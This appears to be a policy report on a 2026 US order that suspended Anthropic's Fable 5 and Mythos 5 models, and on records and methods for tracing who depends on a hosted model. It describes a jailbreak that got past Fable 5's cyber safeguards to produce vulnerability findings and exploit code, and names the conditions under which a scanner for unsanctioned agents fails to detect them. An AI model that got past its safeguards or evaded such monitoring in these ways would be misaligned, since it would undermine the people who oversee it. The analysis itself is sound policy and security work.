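| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | Pingoru |

So a developer that hosts its own model, and whose cloud partners cooperate, can cut off all its customers' access to it in less than five hours on a Friday evening. The technical work may have taken much less time, since Anthropic was still arguing with officials for part of those five hours.

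The cutoff was a suspension and probably not a complete shutdown. Over the next two weeks Anthropic built and tested new safeguards for Fable 5, which it could hardly have done without running the model. Anthropic had never published the weights, so the case did not test whether anyone could stop copies held by others.

### A licence requirement

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to impose export controls on individual companies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter confidentially notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee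 that no review by other departments was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans and lawful permanent residents could legally have kept using both models.

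The letter covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its Seattle office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Anthropic's foreign staff therefore lost access too, including people it might have needed to fix the problem.

It is doubtful that the rule applies to people who only send prompts. It covers a "release" of technology, which BIS has traditionally understood as handing over something like source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access alone doesn't count, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. Fable 5 users see only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to enormous numbers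 of questions. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the deemed export rule excludes compiled software even though skilled people can reverse-engineer it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He suggests that some outputs, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool, could be controlled technology. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already applied to it. The model weights fit the law best, but ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would not have affected those customers.

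The regulation the letter cited is also an odd match, because it concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter also covered a British schoolteacher. Kessler nevertheless told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, so the bureau evidently thinks it could send a letter like June's again.

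### Why Americans lost access too

A developer can estimate where its users are from their network addresses and billing details, and Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries. But location doesn't establish nationality, since a French citizen working in Chicago would look like an American user. To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic needed the verified nationality and residence status of everyone using each account and credential. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, and the order allowed no time to build one.

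Individual accounts were easier to deal with than access through another company's software. If the insurer's letter-writing program had run on Fable 5, Anthropic would have seen only the vendor's credential. It would have needed the vendor to ask every insurer, and every insurer to check its claims handlers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that indirect use could also count as a deemed export, for example when a company's internal software automatically sends a foreign employee's request to the model.

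Even a perfect list of the credentials used by foreign nationals wouldn't have helped much. Suppose 5% of the people using AI products at American companies are foreign nationals, spread at random. A credential shared by 10 people then has a 40% chance of serving at least one foreign national (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one shared by 50 people has a 92% chance. Anthropic would have had to revoke most of its larger customers' credentials unless those customers could block their own foreign staff.

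The company could have asked users to declare their nationality, but it would have risked penalties for every false answer. Cutting everyone off would anger customers, but it was the safe choice because it avoided the risk of criminal liability.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints, as there are for goods with serial numbers. A hosted model does have a chokepoint, its endpoint, which is why the cut-off was quick. But Anthropic couldn't tell who was using the model just by controlling the endpoint.

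Cutting off a named organisation is much easier. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company some weeks before the directive to end one telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and that the company did so quickly. The June directive defined its targets by a personal attribute that Anthropic had never recorded. Anthropic didn't try to separate its users, so the case provides no evidence that a developer could enforce such an order selectively on a mass-market model.

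### What customers saw

Other Claude models stayed available throughout. GitHub had offered Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant since the model's release. On 12 June it suspended the model in every version of Copilot and told users that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were unaffected (GitHub, 2026). AWS gave its customers a similar assurance. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026) reports that some users of Microsoft's office assistant also lost Fable 5.

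Netlify posted its notice about six hours after users lost access. It marked the incident resolved on 15 June, when Fable 5 was still unavailable everywhere. Anyone who relied on status pages to judge whether the model was back would have been misled.

Customers who switched to another Claude model may have put extra load on it. IsDown (2026) logged elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm on 12 June, 73 minutes after Anthropic's suspension notice. The timing is consistent with extra load, but IsDown also logged errors on at least one Claude model on most days that week.

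The evidence of financial losses is thin. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's complaint, which described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform". These are a plaintiff's claims about a model that had been on sale for three days.

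Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Their claim is believable because Mythos 5 was intended for such work, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Anthropic mentions the June withdrawal as a risk in the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns that similar measures could cause "significant reputational harm" but gives no figure for lost revenue. Its warning of "material revenue losses" refers to February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

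Fable 5 had been available only briefly, which probably limited the damage. Businesses using Copilot had to switch the model on themselves, and many presumably had not yet done so. But Greenberg Traurig points out that some products automatically adopt the newest model, so a company could have come to depend on Fable 5 without deciding to. Withdrawing a model after a year on sale would be a much harder test and would require continuity plans that hardly mattered here.

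### Was the order justified?

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter beyond the laws he cited, so the government's case must be inferred from interviews and testimony. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak with the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

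Officials had other reasons for distrust. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Kessler told the committee that the basis for the order was the government's own assessment of the risks of letting the model spread, not Jassy's call.

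The government's best argument relies on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the same abilities. A working bypass was therefore serious even if the first example was harmless. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who makes a similar point: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

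Anthropic replied that this bypass was narrow and consisted essentially of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which is everyday work for people who defend software. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

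Anthropic later tested the claim and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

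Anthropic has the stronger case on the jailbreak itself. It is an interested party, but its evidence is specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it. Kessler told the committee that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles technical assessments. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order is hard to explain as a response to weak safeguards. Worries about who had Mythos would explain it better, but the appropriate response to those worries was action against particular organisations.

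Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the earlier Pentagon dispute. His denial became less persuasive when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

### How access came back

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. Ten days later, Lutnick allowed the organisations named in an annex to a new letter to use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government could list its users.

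The new letter also covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and of each organisation listed in the annex, so Anthropic no longer had to check users' nationality, only which organisation an account belonged to. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost 19 days. Anthropic planned to restore access on its own services first, then on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was answering requests on AWS on 1 July.

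Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to detect the technique in the Amazon report. This in effect replaced the suspension with a capability restriction. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The 30 June letter also relied on promises from Anthropic. According to Baran, the company agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic also lists early access for government testers and computing power for their research. Commerce may bring back the licence requirement if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

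The four members of Congress had asked on 18 June what criteria would decide when the controls ended, and who would apply them. Lutnick's signature on the letters showed who would apply them, but the letters set no general standard. Another developer that received such a letter would know what Anthropic had agreed to, but not how much of it was necessary.

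## Which records can show who depends on a model?

In June 2026 Mythos 5 had a list of approved users, but Fable 5 did not. Several kinds of record could supply parts of such a list for a mass-market model, although most exist for other purposes. Software inventories list a product's components and customer records list its buyers, but few of either extend beyond the next company in the supply chain.

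### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components and the components inside them. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a security team can search its lists instead of asking every supplier. An AI bill of materials adds the models, datasets and outside services that an AI system uses. The product's maker normally writes the list, so the vendor in the insurance example would write the one for its letter program.

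Official guidance is recent. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of "minimum elements" in May 2026, following a shorter vision paper in June 2025. The roughly 50 elements fall into seven groups, covering the list itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Only a few matter for a shutdown, mainly the model's name, identifier, version and producer, and a description of data flows, which can include endpoints and the interfaces of external services.

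In July the U.S. cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 17 partner bodies updated the general guidance on listing software components. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) applies to AI systems too, but adds no fields for them. It recommends a new list for every release, including indirect components. The list's author should also mark whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. In an emergency, an official could use this to decide whether to press the author for an answer or look elsewhere.

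All this guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the G7 document could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a list of optional elements can't serve as a minimum, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They warn that companies may spend heavily on data of little use. A shutdown mandate could avoid much of this by requiring only the few fields it needs.

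Companies mostly exchange these lists in two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, which can describe software, models, outside services and the dependencies among them. SPDX treats a model as an "AI package" and uses separate statements to connect it to other items. The conformance rules of SPDX's *AI* profile require exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence for each package, but they don't require an endpoint. A fully conforming record can therefore be useless for tracing a hosted model.

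#### An example entry

Suppose the vendor sells the letter program and a program that sorts incoming complaints, and also runs a client portal that uses the letter program. A shortened CycloneDX record of its services could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 12,
  "metadata": { "timestamp": "2026-11-30T09:00:00Z" },
  "components": [
    { "bom-ref": "portal", "type": "application",
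      "name": "Client Portal", "version": "3.0" },
    { "bom-ref": "letters", "type": "application",
      "name": "Letter Writer", "version": "4.2" },
    { "bom-ref": "sorter", "type": "application",
      "name": "Complaint Sorter", "version": "1.8" },
    { "bom-ref": "model-51", "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "publisher": "Example Developer",
      "name": "example-model", "version": "5.1" },
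    { "bom-ref": "model-49", "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "publisher": "Example Developer",
      "name": "example-model", "version": "4.9" }
  ],
  "services": [
    { "bom-ref": "api", "name": "Example Developer API",
      "endpoints": ["/v1/generate"] }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "portal", "dependsOn": ["letters"] },
    { "ref": "letters", "dependsOn": ["api", "model-51"] },
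    { "ref": "sorter", "dependsOn": ["api", "model-49"] }
  ]
}
```

The vendor now receives an order against version 5.1 of the model and needs to know which of its services call that version. A search program finds the component with that name and version and reads its label, `model-51`. It then checks the dependencies for entries that list `model-51` and finds one, the Letter Writer.

Searching again for `letters` finds the Client Portal, which does not call the model directly but will lose its letter function. Nothing depends on the portal, so the search ends there. The Complaint Sorter uses version 4.9 and should keep working if the developer withdraws only version 5.1, but it would fail if the developer closed the whole endpoint.

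The insurer doesn't appear in this file because a bill of materials lists a product's dependencies, however many layers deep, but not who relies on the product. If the insurer kept its own list naming the Letter Writer, an official could join the two files and recover the whole chain. This works only if both companies identify the product the same way, and Friedman and Leiserson note that names and version numbers are often inconsistent even for ordinary software.

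#### Where the lists fall short

Hosted models are harder to identify than downloaded ones. A company that holds a model's file can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The letter vendor has no file, so under the G7 guidance it would enter the hash as "unknown" and rely on the name and version the developer gives. Many developers offer names that always point to their newest model. A vendor that records such a name has an accurate list of what its program requests, but the list won't show which version handled each request.

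The record for a fine-tuned model also needs a field naming the older model it was made from, like the "ancestors" entry in CycloneDX's sample record for a speech model. With that field filled in, whoever enforces an order against a model could also find the models that other companies made from it.

Tools can automate some of this work for published models. The open-source *AIBOM Generator* from OWASP, a software security foundation, produces a CycloneDX file for models on Hugging Face and scores the file's completeness. The file describes the model but not the products that use it. OWASP's separate *AI Bill of Materials (AIBOM) Project* is developing a broader framework for documenting how companies build, train and deploy models.

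The lists also go out of date quickly. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that sending a new list for each change could overwhelm both sender and recipient, and suggests that customers could fetch snapshots automatically. With AI products, an engineer can also switch to another model by editing one setting, without releasing new software. Agents may start, use several tools and disappear within minutes. Friedman and Leiserson accept that a bill of materials can't capture the state of such a system at a particular moment. If an engineer never records a dependency, only other methods, such as examining network traffic, will find it.

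### Customer records and identity checks

For direct customers, the developer's own records are better than any bill of materials. An account record typically contains the customer's name, billing address and contacts, while usage logs record which credential called which model version and when. The developer can use these to quickly list every account that used version 5.1 in the past week, even if the customers keep no inventories. The logs stay current because the system writes them automatically, but contact details go out of date, so a shutdown notice may go to an engineer who left two years ago. Cloud platforms have equivalent records for customers who buy access through them.

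Identity checks make the name on an account more reliable, but they don't identify the companies that rely on the account holder's services. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations that want to use some of its models to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document belonging to one person acting for the organisation.

A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would go further by requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. But the proposal covers rented computing power, not access to hosted models, and it wouldn't help identify an American hospital that depends on a model.

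A vendor can also help the developer tell its clients apart without naming them. OpenAI's programming interface has an optional field for a stable label for each end user, and the company recommends making the labels by scrambling names or email addresses. Vendors could send similar labels for client organisations. The developer could then count the clients that use a model and suspend one of them, while only the vendor would know which label belongs to the hospital. This works only if the vendor cooperates, because the developer can't tell clients apart if the vendor sends the same label for all of them.

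### Contracts that pass customer lists along

Some software companies already use contracts to learn who buys through a reseller. Microsoft's programme for cloud resellers requires each customer to accept an agreement directly with Microsoft, and the reseller must supply the details of the person who accepted it. This arrangement is easier when the customer knows it is buying a Microsoft product. The letter vendor sells under its own name and may not want its clients to know how much of the work another company's model does.

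European data protection law gives clients a partial record of the companies their vendors use. A company that processes personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation before using another processor. A European insurer can therefore usually find out which AI company its vendor sends letters to, if the letters contain personal data. The vendor's list of subcontractors names the AI company and often gives its location and purpose, but rarely the model version.

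Friedman and Leiserson offer model wording for government contracts that is closer to what a shutdown requires. A contractor would have to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in each AI system, good enough to assess newly discovered risks in time. This wording covers suppliers, so a shutdown mandate would need a matching clause about customers. Each reseller would record, for every client, an emergency contact, the product and model version in use, whether a safety-critical service depends on it, and any fallback. The reseller would update these records whenever a client joins, leaves or changes version, and would have to impose the same duty on any client that resells the product.

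Without that last duty, the clause would bind only the developer's 20 vendors. In the earlier example with an extra layer of resale, it would identify at most 10,200 of the 15,200 organisations that depended on the model, missing the 5,000 at the end of the chain.

Contracts are a weak way to make resellers keep complete customer lists. A developer may not notice that a reseller's list is incomplete until it needs the list, and it has little reason to drop a profitable reseller for poor record-keeping. A legal duty would be stronger, but the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't include one. With open-weight models, there may be no customer contract, only a public licence and an unknown number of downloads.

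### Public registers

Three public or supervisory records cover some of the organisations that private lists miss.

| Record | Who files | What an entry describes | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | Providers, and public authorities that use the systems | The system, its provider, its purpose and whether it is on the market | Filers must keep their entries current |
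| US federal AI inventories | Most federal agencies, but not the Defense Department or intelligence agencies | Each use of AI, including its purpose and stage of development | Yearly |
| EU financial sector's register of technology suppliers | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Each technology contract, its supplier and the business function it supports | Firms maintain it; supervisors collect a yearly snapshot |

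The EU database will have large gaps for this purpose. Private deployers don't have to register, and the letter program wouldn't appear because drafting replies to complaints isn't normally a high-risk use. Part of the database, covering areas such as policing and migration, will be closed to the public.

The American inventories cover more ordinary uses. The combined inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries from 37 agencies. An official could use it to find an agency with a chatbot for benefits questions, but would probably have to call the agency to learn which version of the model the chatbot uses. The inventory is still useful for identifying which agencies to call, at least within the government.

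#### The financial sector's register

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied in the EU since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a "register of information" on their contracts for technology services. For services that support critical functions, the register also lists important subcontractors and records how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether there is an exit plan, and what would happen if the service ended. Few other records describe the effects of losing a service, which an official most needs to know before ordering a shutdown.

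If the insurer were European, it would list its letter vendor in this register. It would also have to list the model's developer if the program supported a critical function and the developer was essential to the service. The register wouldn't show the model version.

The sector had great difficulty producing the data. In 2024 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, ran a trial collection. Just over 1,000 firms volunteered, filling in draft templates and submitting them through their national supervisors. The European authorities ran 116 data-quality checks on each file and returned the errors. Only 6.5% of the nearly 1,000 registers they analysed passed every check, though half of the others failed fewer than five.

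A record can fail a check even when its dependency information is correct. AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a paper from a trade association for financial firms, reports that many common errors in the first official collection in 2025 were minor technical ones, such as incorrect capitalization. AFME's members want lighter requirements, but the paper's examples are specific. National authorities demanded different file formats, and every supplier needed an official identification code that many had no duty to obtain.

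A register can pass the checks and still be wrong. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* announced a further round of quality checks for April 2026, and its examples of bad entries include a parent company with the code "9999999DUMMY99999999". A file with that entry may have the right structure, but a supervisor can't use it to find out who owns the supplier.

Later collections suggest that the process is still difficult. CSSF's *DORA* (2026), a notice from Luxembourg's financial supervisor, reported that only 40% of firms had filed by 16 March, though many of the others may have been waiting until closer to the 31 March deadline. By August, AFM's *DORA-update 7* (2026) described significant progress among Dutch firms, but also several areas that needed improvement.

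Even so, the supervisors have already used the registers' 2025 data to identify the technology companies on which the financial sector depends most, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. They named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Banks that use a model through one of these platforms may appear in the data only as customers of the platform. The ECB says it will focus on subcontracting, and this work could improve the records of such links.

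The registers' biggest limitation in an emergency is their age. Those that firms filed in March 2026 described their contracts on 31 December 2025. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, the supervisors' data was more than five months old and predated the model's release. Just before the next collection, the data will be almost 15 months old. A firm's own copy may be more recent, since the law requires firms to keep it up to date.

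### Cost, secrecy and a target list for attackers

DORA shows that the cost of keeping these records rises quickly when a register has many fields and several purposes. A shutdown register could be much smaller. The letter vendor already knows its 500 clients because it invoices them, and it knows which models its program calls. Linking the two lists and adding an emergency contact is far less work than documenting every dataset behind a model.

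The trade-secret objection also depends on which fields a mandate requires. Finding out who will lose service doesn't require knowing the origins of training data, which Friedman and Leiserson expect the largest developers to withhold as trade secrets. The client list is more sensitive. Developers increasingly sell finished products as well as models, so a vendor that gives the developer its client list may be helping a competitor.

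Privacy concerns are most serious when records identify individuals. Identity documents are valuable to thieves, and in October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. A shutdown rarely requires such documents, unless the order is based on nationality, like the June directive. Knowing that a hospital uses a model is enough to warn the hospital, which can then warn its own staff.

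A complete central map would also be useful to attackers. It would show them which endpoint or vendor outage would interrupt the most hospitals or banks, and which hospitals and banks had no fallback. Access controls reduce the risk, but a breach could still expose the whole map.

Keeping the detailed records inside each firm avoids much of this danger. Friedman and Leiserson suggest first requiring suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer specific questions about it, without handing over the full inventory. They cite an American procurement rule that requires contractors to certify that they don't use parts from three named Chinese companies. But regulators and customers must trust a firm's statement that its records exist and are adequate. Friedman and Leiserson propose outside certification and the existing laws against false claims as safeguards.

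The same approach could work for client lists. A developer that received an order would pass it to its vendors, and each vendor would notify its own clients, so the developer would never see the full list. The vendors would tell the regulator how many clients were affected and name any that provide critical services.

This protects the vendors' clients but makes the response slower and less certain. Suppose each of the 20 vendors in the earlier example independently has a 90% chance of responding on time. On average, 18 would do so, and the notice would reach about 9,200 of the 10,200 dependent organisations. The chance that all 20 respond on time is only 12% (0.9²⁰), so the notice would probably miss at least one vendor's clients.

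The best compromise is probably a small central register listing each reseller's emergency contact and the few services whose failure could endanger lives. Firms would keep all other records. Regulators could send resellers unannounced test requests to check which can produce an accurate list within hours. Public authorities would still have to protect the central register, but a theft would reveal only the emergency contacts and a short list of critical services.

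## How can dependencies that nobody recorded be found?

Suppose an analyst at the insurance company writes a twenty-line script that sends each new complaint to a model and sorts the results by urgency. The analyst pays for the model through a personal account. No AI bill of materials lists the script, and the developer's records contain only the analyst's name and card details. If the developer withdraws the model, the sorting stops, and colleagues may not know why.

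An unrecorded dependency still leaves traces in network traffic, payments and code. Most organisations have to search for these themselves, because outsiders cannot access their logs. However, outsiders can search public code and websites, and can query an endpoint to work out which model it uses.

### How common is unapproved use?

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 2024 and found that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. Both companies sell AI products, but *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other industry surveys, including Australian ones.

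Banning AI doesn't end its use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, three of whom admitted using AI on a personal laptop while keeping it off company devices.

These figures are self-reported, and people who hide their use from an employer may also hide it from a survey. They are also counts of people, whereas a shutdown planner needs a count of services. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish emails loses little if it disappears. Scripts and agents that run unattended matter far more, and Canale and Soulis say that measuring how common they are would require a field study.

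### Network traffic, gateways and bills

Before the script can connect to the model, the analyst's computer has to look up the numeric address for the endpoint's name. The company's domain-name server can log this lookup. A web proxy, a server that office traffic passes through to reach the internet, can log the connection that follows. Searching both logs for the endpoint names of AI developers produces a list of machines that use models.

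The search works only for names that somebody has already listed. Microsoft's discovery service compares traffic with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications and can't find any that are missing. A reseller's endpoint at an unfamiliar address looks like any other website. The logs also identify the machine but not the program, so an approved product and the analyst's script look the same if they call the same developer. Laptops used at home may not appear in the logs.

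Software installed on each computer can link a network connection to the program using it. Canale and Soulis built such a scanner for Windows and tested it on one workstation with 12 imitation agents and nine harmless programs. It detected every agent in most of its runs and flagged none of the harmless programs. Two simpler rules for finding programs that held an outside connection and ran system commands each flagged four of the nine harmless programs.

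The researchers had corrected the scanner using some of the same tests, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform in an ordinary office. Its failures are more informative. It missed an agent that used an unlisted reseller, one that ran for only five seconds, and one that ran inside a virtual machine.

The scanner's results also depended on timing, because it relied partly on the computer's temporary memory of recent name lookups. In one experiment, 12 agents each kept a connection open for six minutes. After 295 seconds the scanner could no longer tell where any of the connections led, although all were still open. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. In another experiment, an agent worked in short bursts, and only 15 of 40 scans at random moments detected it.

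Logging every lookup as it happens would avoid much of this, though it would require storing more data. Developers could also reserve numeric addresses for their models and publish them, as Anthropic does. These addresses identify a connection even when the name is no longer available, and a shutdown mandate could require them at little cost.

A gateway, a server through which a company sends its requests to models, keeps a better record. Its log can show the application, credential, model version and time of each call. If a regulator orders version 5.1 withdrawn, the company can search the log for the affected applications. But the log omits any program that bypasses the gateway, as the analyst's script does.

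Gateways also seem to be rare in open-source software. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied changes that programmers made to applications after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced a model's retirement. Only 3% of the changes were in code that already used a gateway or a similar layer.

Billing records can reveal some programs that bypass a gateway. A cloud bill may list charges by account and model, and an expense claim may expose the analyst's subscription. Companies keep bills for years, so the records can also reveal a service that runs once a quarter, which a month of traffic logs could easily miss. But bills arrive weeks after a service starts, and they don't include free tools, which 70% of the AI users in the 48,000-person survey relied on. They also don't show models built into other products, so the insurer's invoice for the letter program lists the vendor's fee but not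 the model.

### Searching code and leaked keys

Programmers usually write a model's name directly into their code. In 94% of the changes that Kim examined, they had to edit the source code, not just a settings file or documentation. A company can therefore find many dependencies by searching its code for model names, endpoint addresses and the software packages that AI developers supply for calling their models.

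A code search can find a program that runs once a year long before it appears in any traffic log. It misses purchased software whose code the company doesn't have, programs that fetch the model's name from a database when they start, and scripts saved only on a laptop. The results also need checking. When two people independently reviewed 300 of Kim's matches, they agreed that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. Many of the others only updated a document or list that mentioned it.

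Searching code for addresses can also uncover resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They first found 92 projects that called language models in the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. Of these projects, 21 used an unofficial reseller. They then searched GitHub for those resellers' addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated this until no new ones turned up.

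The search found 17 resellers, which 187 papers had used. Companies could add the resellers' addresses to the catalogues they use to monitor traffic. But the search began with academic code, so it could easily have missed resellers that serve only private businesses.

Leaked API keys can also help find unrecorded dependencies. The developer that issued a key knows which account it belongs to, and the website where the key appears may show what the account holder uses it for. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and tested each candidate with a harmless request. Of 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 181 worked, and these appeared on 256 sites.

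Searching source code alone would have missed many of the exposed keys. In JavaScript, the language that runs in web browsers, 62% of the exposures were in files that software tools assemble when a company publishes its site.

Security companies report much larger numbers. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaks, counts 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025 in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). SC Media reports that GitGuardian found about 1.28 million AI-related leaks that year. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that an earlier GitGuardian count depends on what the detector looks for and doesn't show that any key still worked. An investigator can use leaked keys to find careless projects, but not to learn about companies that protect their credentials.

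### Tracing a request

The letter program may consist of a dozen small services, only one of which calls the model. Tracing shows which of the others rely on the model indirectly. The first service to receive a request attaches a random identifier to it. Each later service logs the identifier and passes it on, and a central program joins the log entries with the same identifier into a trace. If a trace starts at the client portal and ends at the model's endpoint, the portal uses the model, even if the dependency map has no arrow between them.

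A single service that fails to pass on the identifier breaks the trace. Many companies also keep only a sample of traces to save storage. If a company keeps 1%, a service that calls the model 20 times a day has an 18% chance of appearing in the sample on a given day (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about a 76% chance over a week. Traces usually stop at the company's boundary, so the developer can't follow one back through the vendor to the insurer.

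### Which model is answering?

An investigator may find an endpoint without learning which model it runs. The vendor may refuse to name its supplier, or a reseller may advertise one model and run another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that the substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned version or an unrelated model. Customers want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for, but an official enforcing a shutdown wants to know whether the endpoint runs the model named in the order, whatever its label.

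An investigator who can't inspect the weights has to rely on the endpoint's answers as evidence. One method requires access to a genuine copy of the suspected model. The investigator sends the same questions to the copy and to the unlabelled endpoint, then uses a statistical test to check whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

Model fingerprinting compares a system's answers with a library of answers from known models, so it can suggest which model is running. A program called LLMmap does this with eight chosen questions, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026). Fingerprinting can work without the developer's help because it typically relies on a model's natural behaviour rather than on a watermark, which *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes as a signal that someone deliberately embeds.

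The questions can be very simple. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes tests on 165 models that used one-word questions, such as asking for a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to favour particular answers. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of each answer from two models, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between them:

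JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. Suppose one model answers 42 half the time and 73 the other half, while another splits its answers equally between 42 and 37. In *M*, 42 has a share of 0.5, and 73 and 37 have 0.25 each, which gives a distance of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of both approaches on six endpoints they set up themselves. Three ran the advertised model, and three ran a substitute. The table compares their results with those for the one-word questions.

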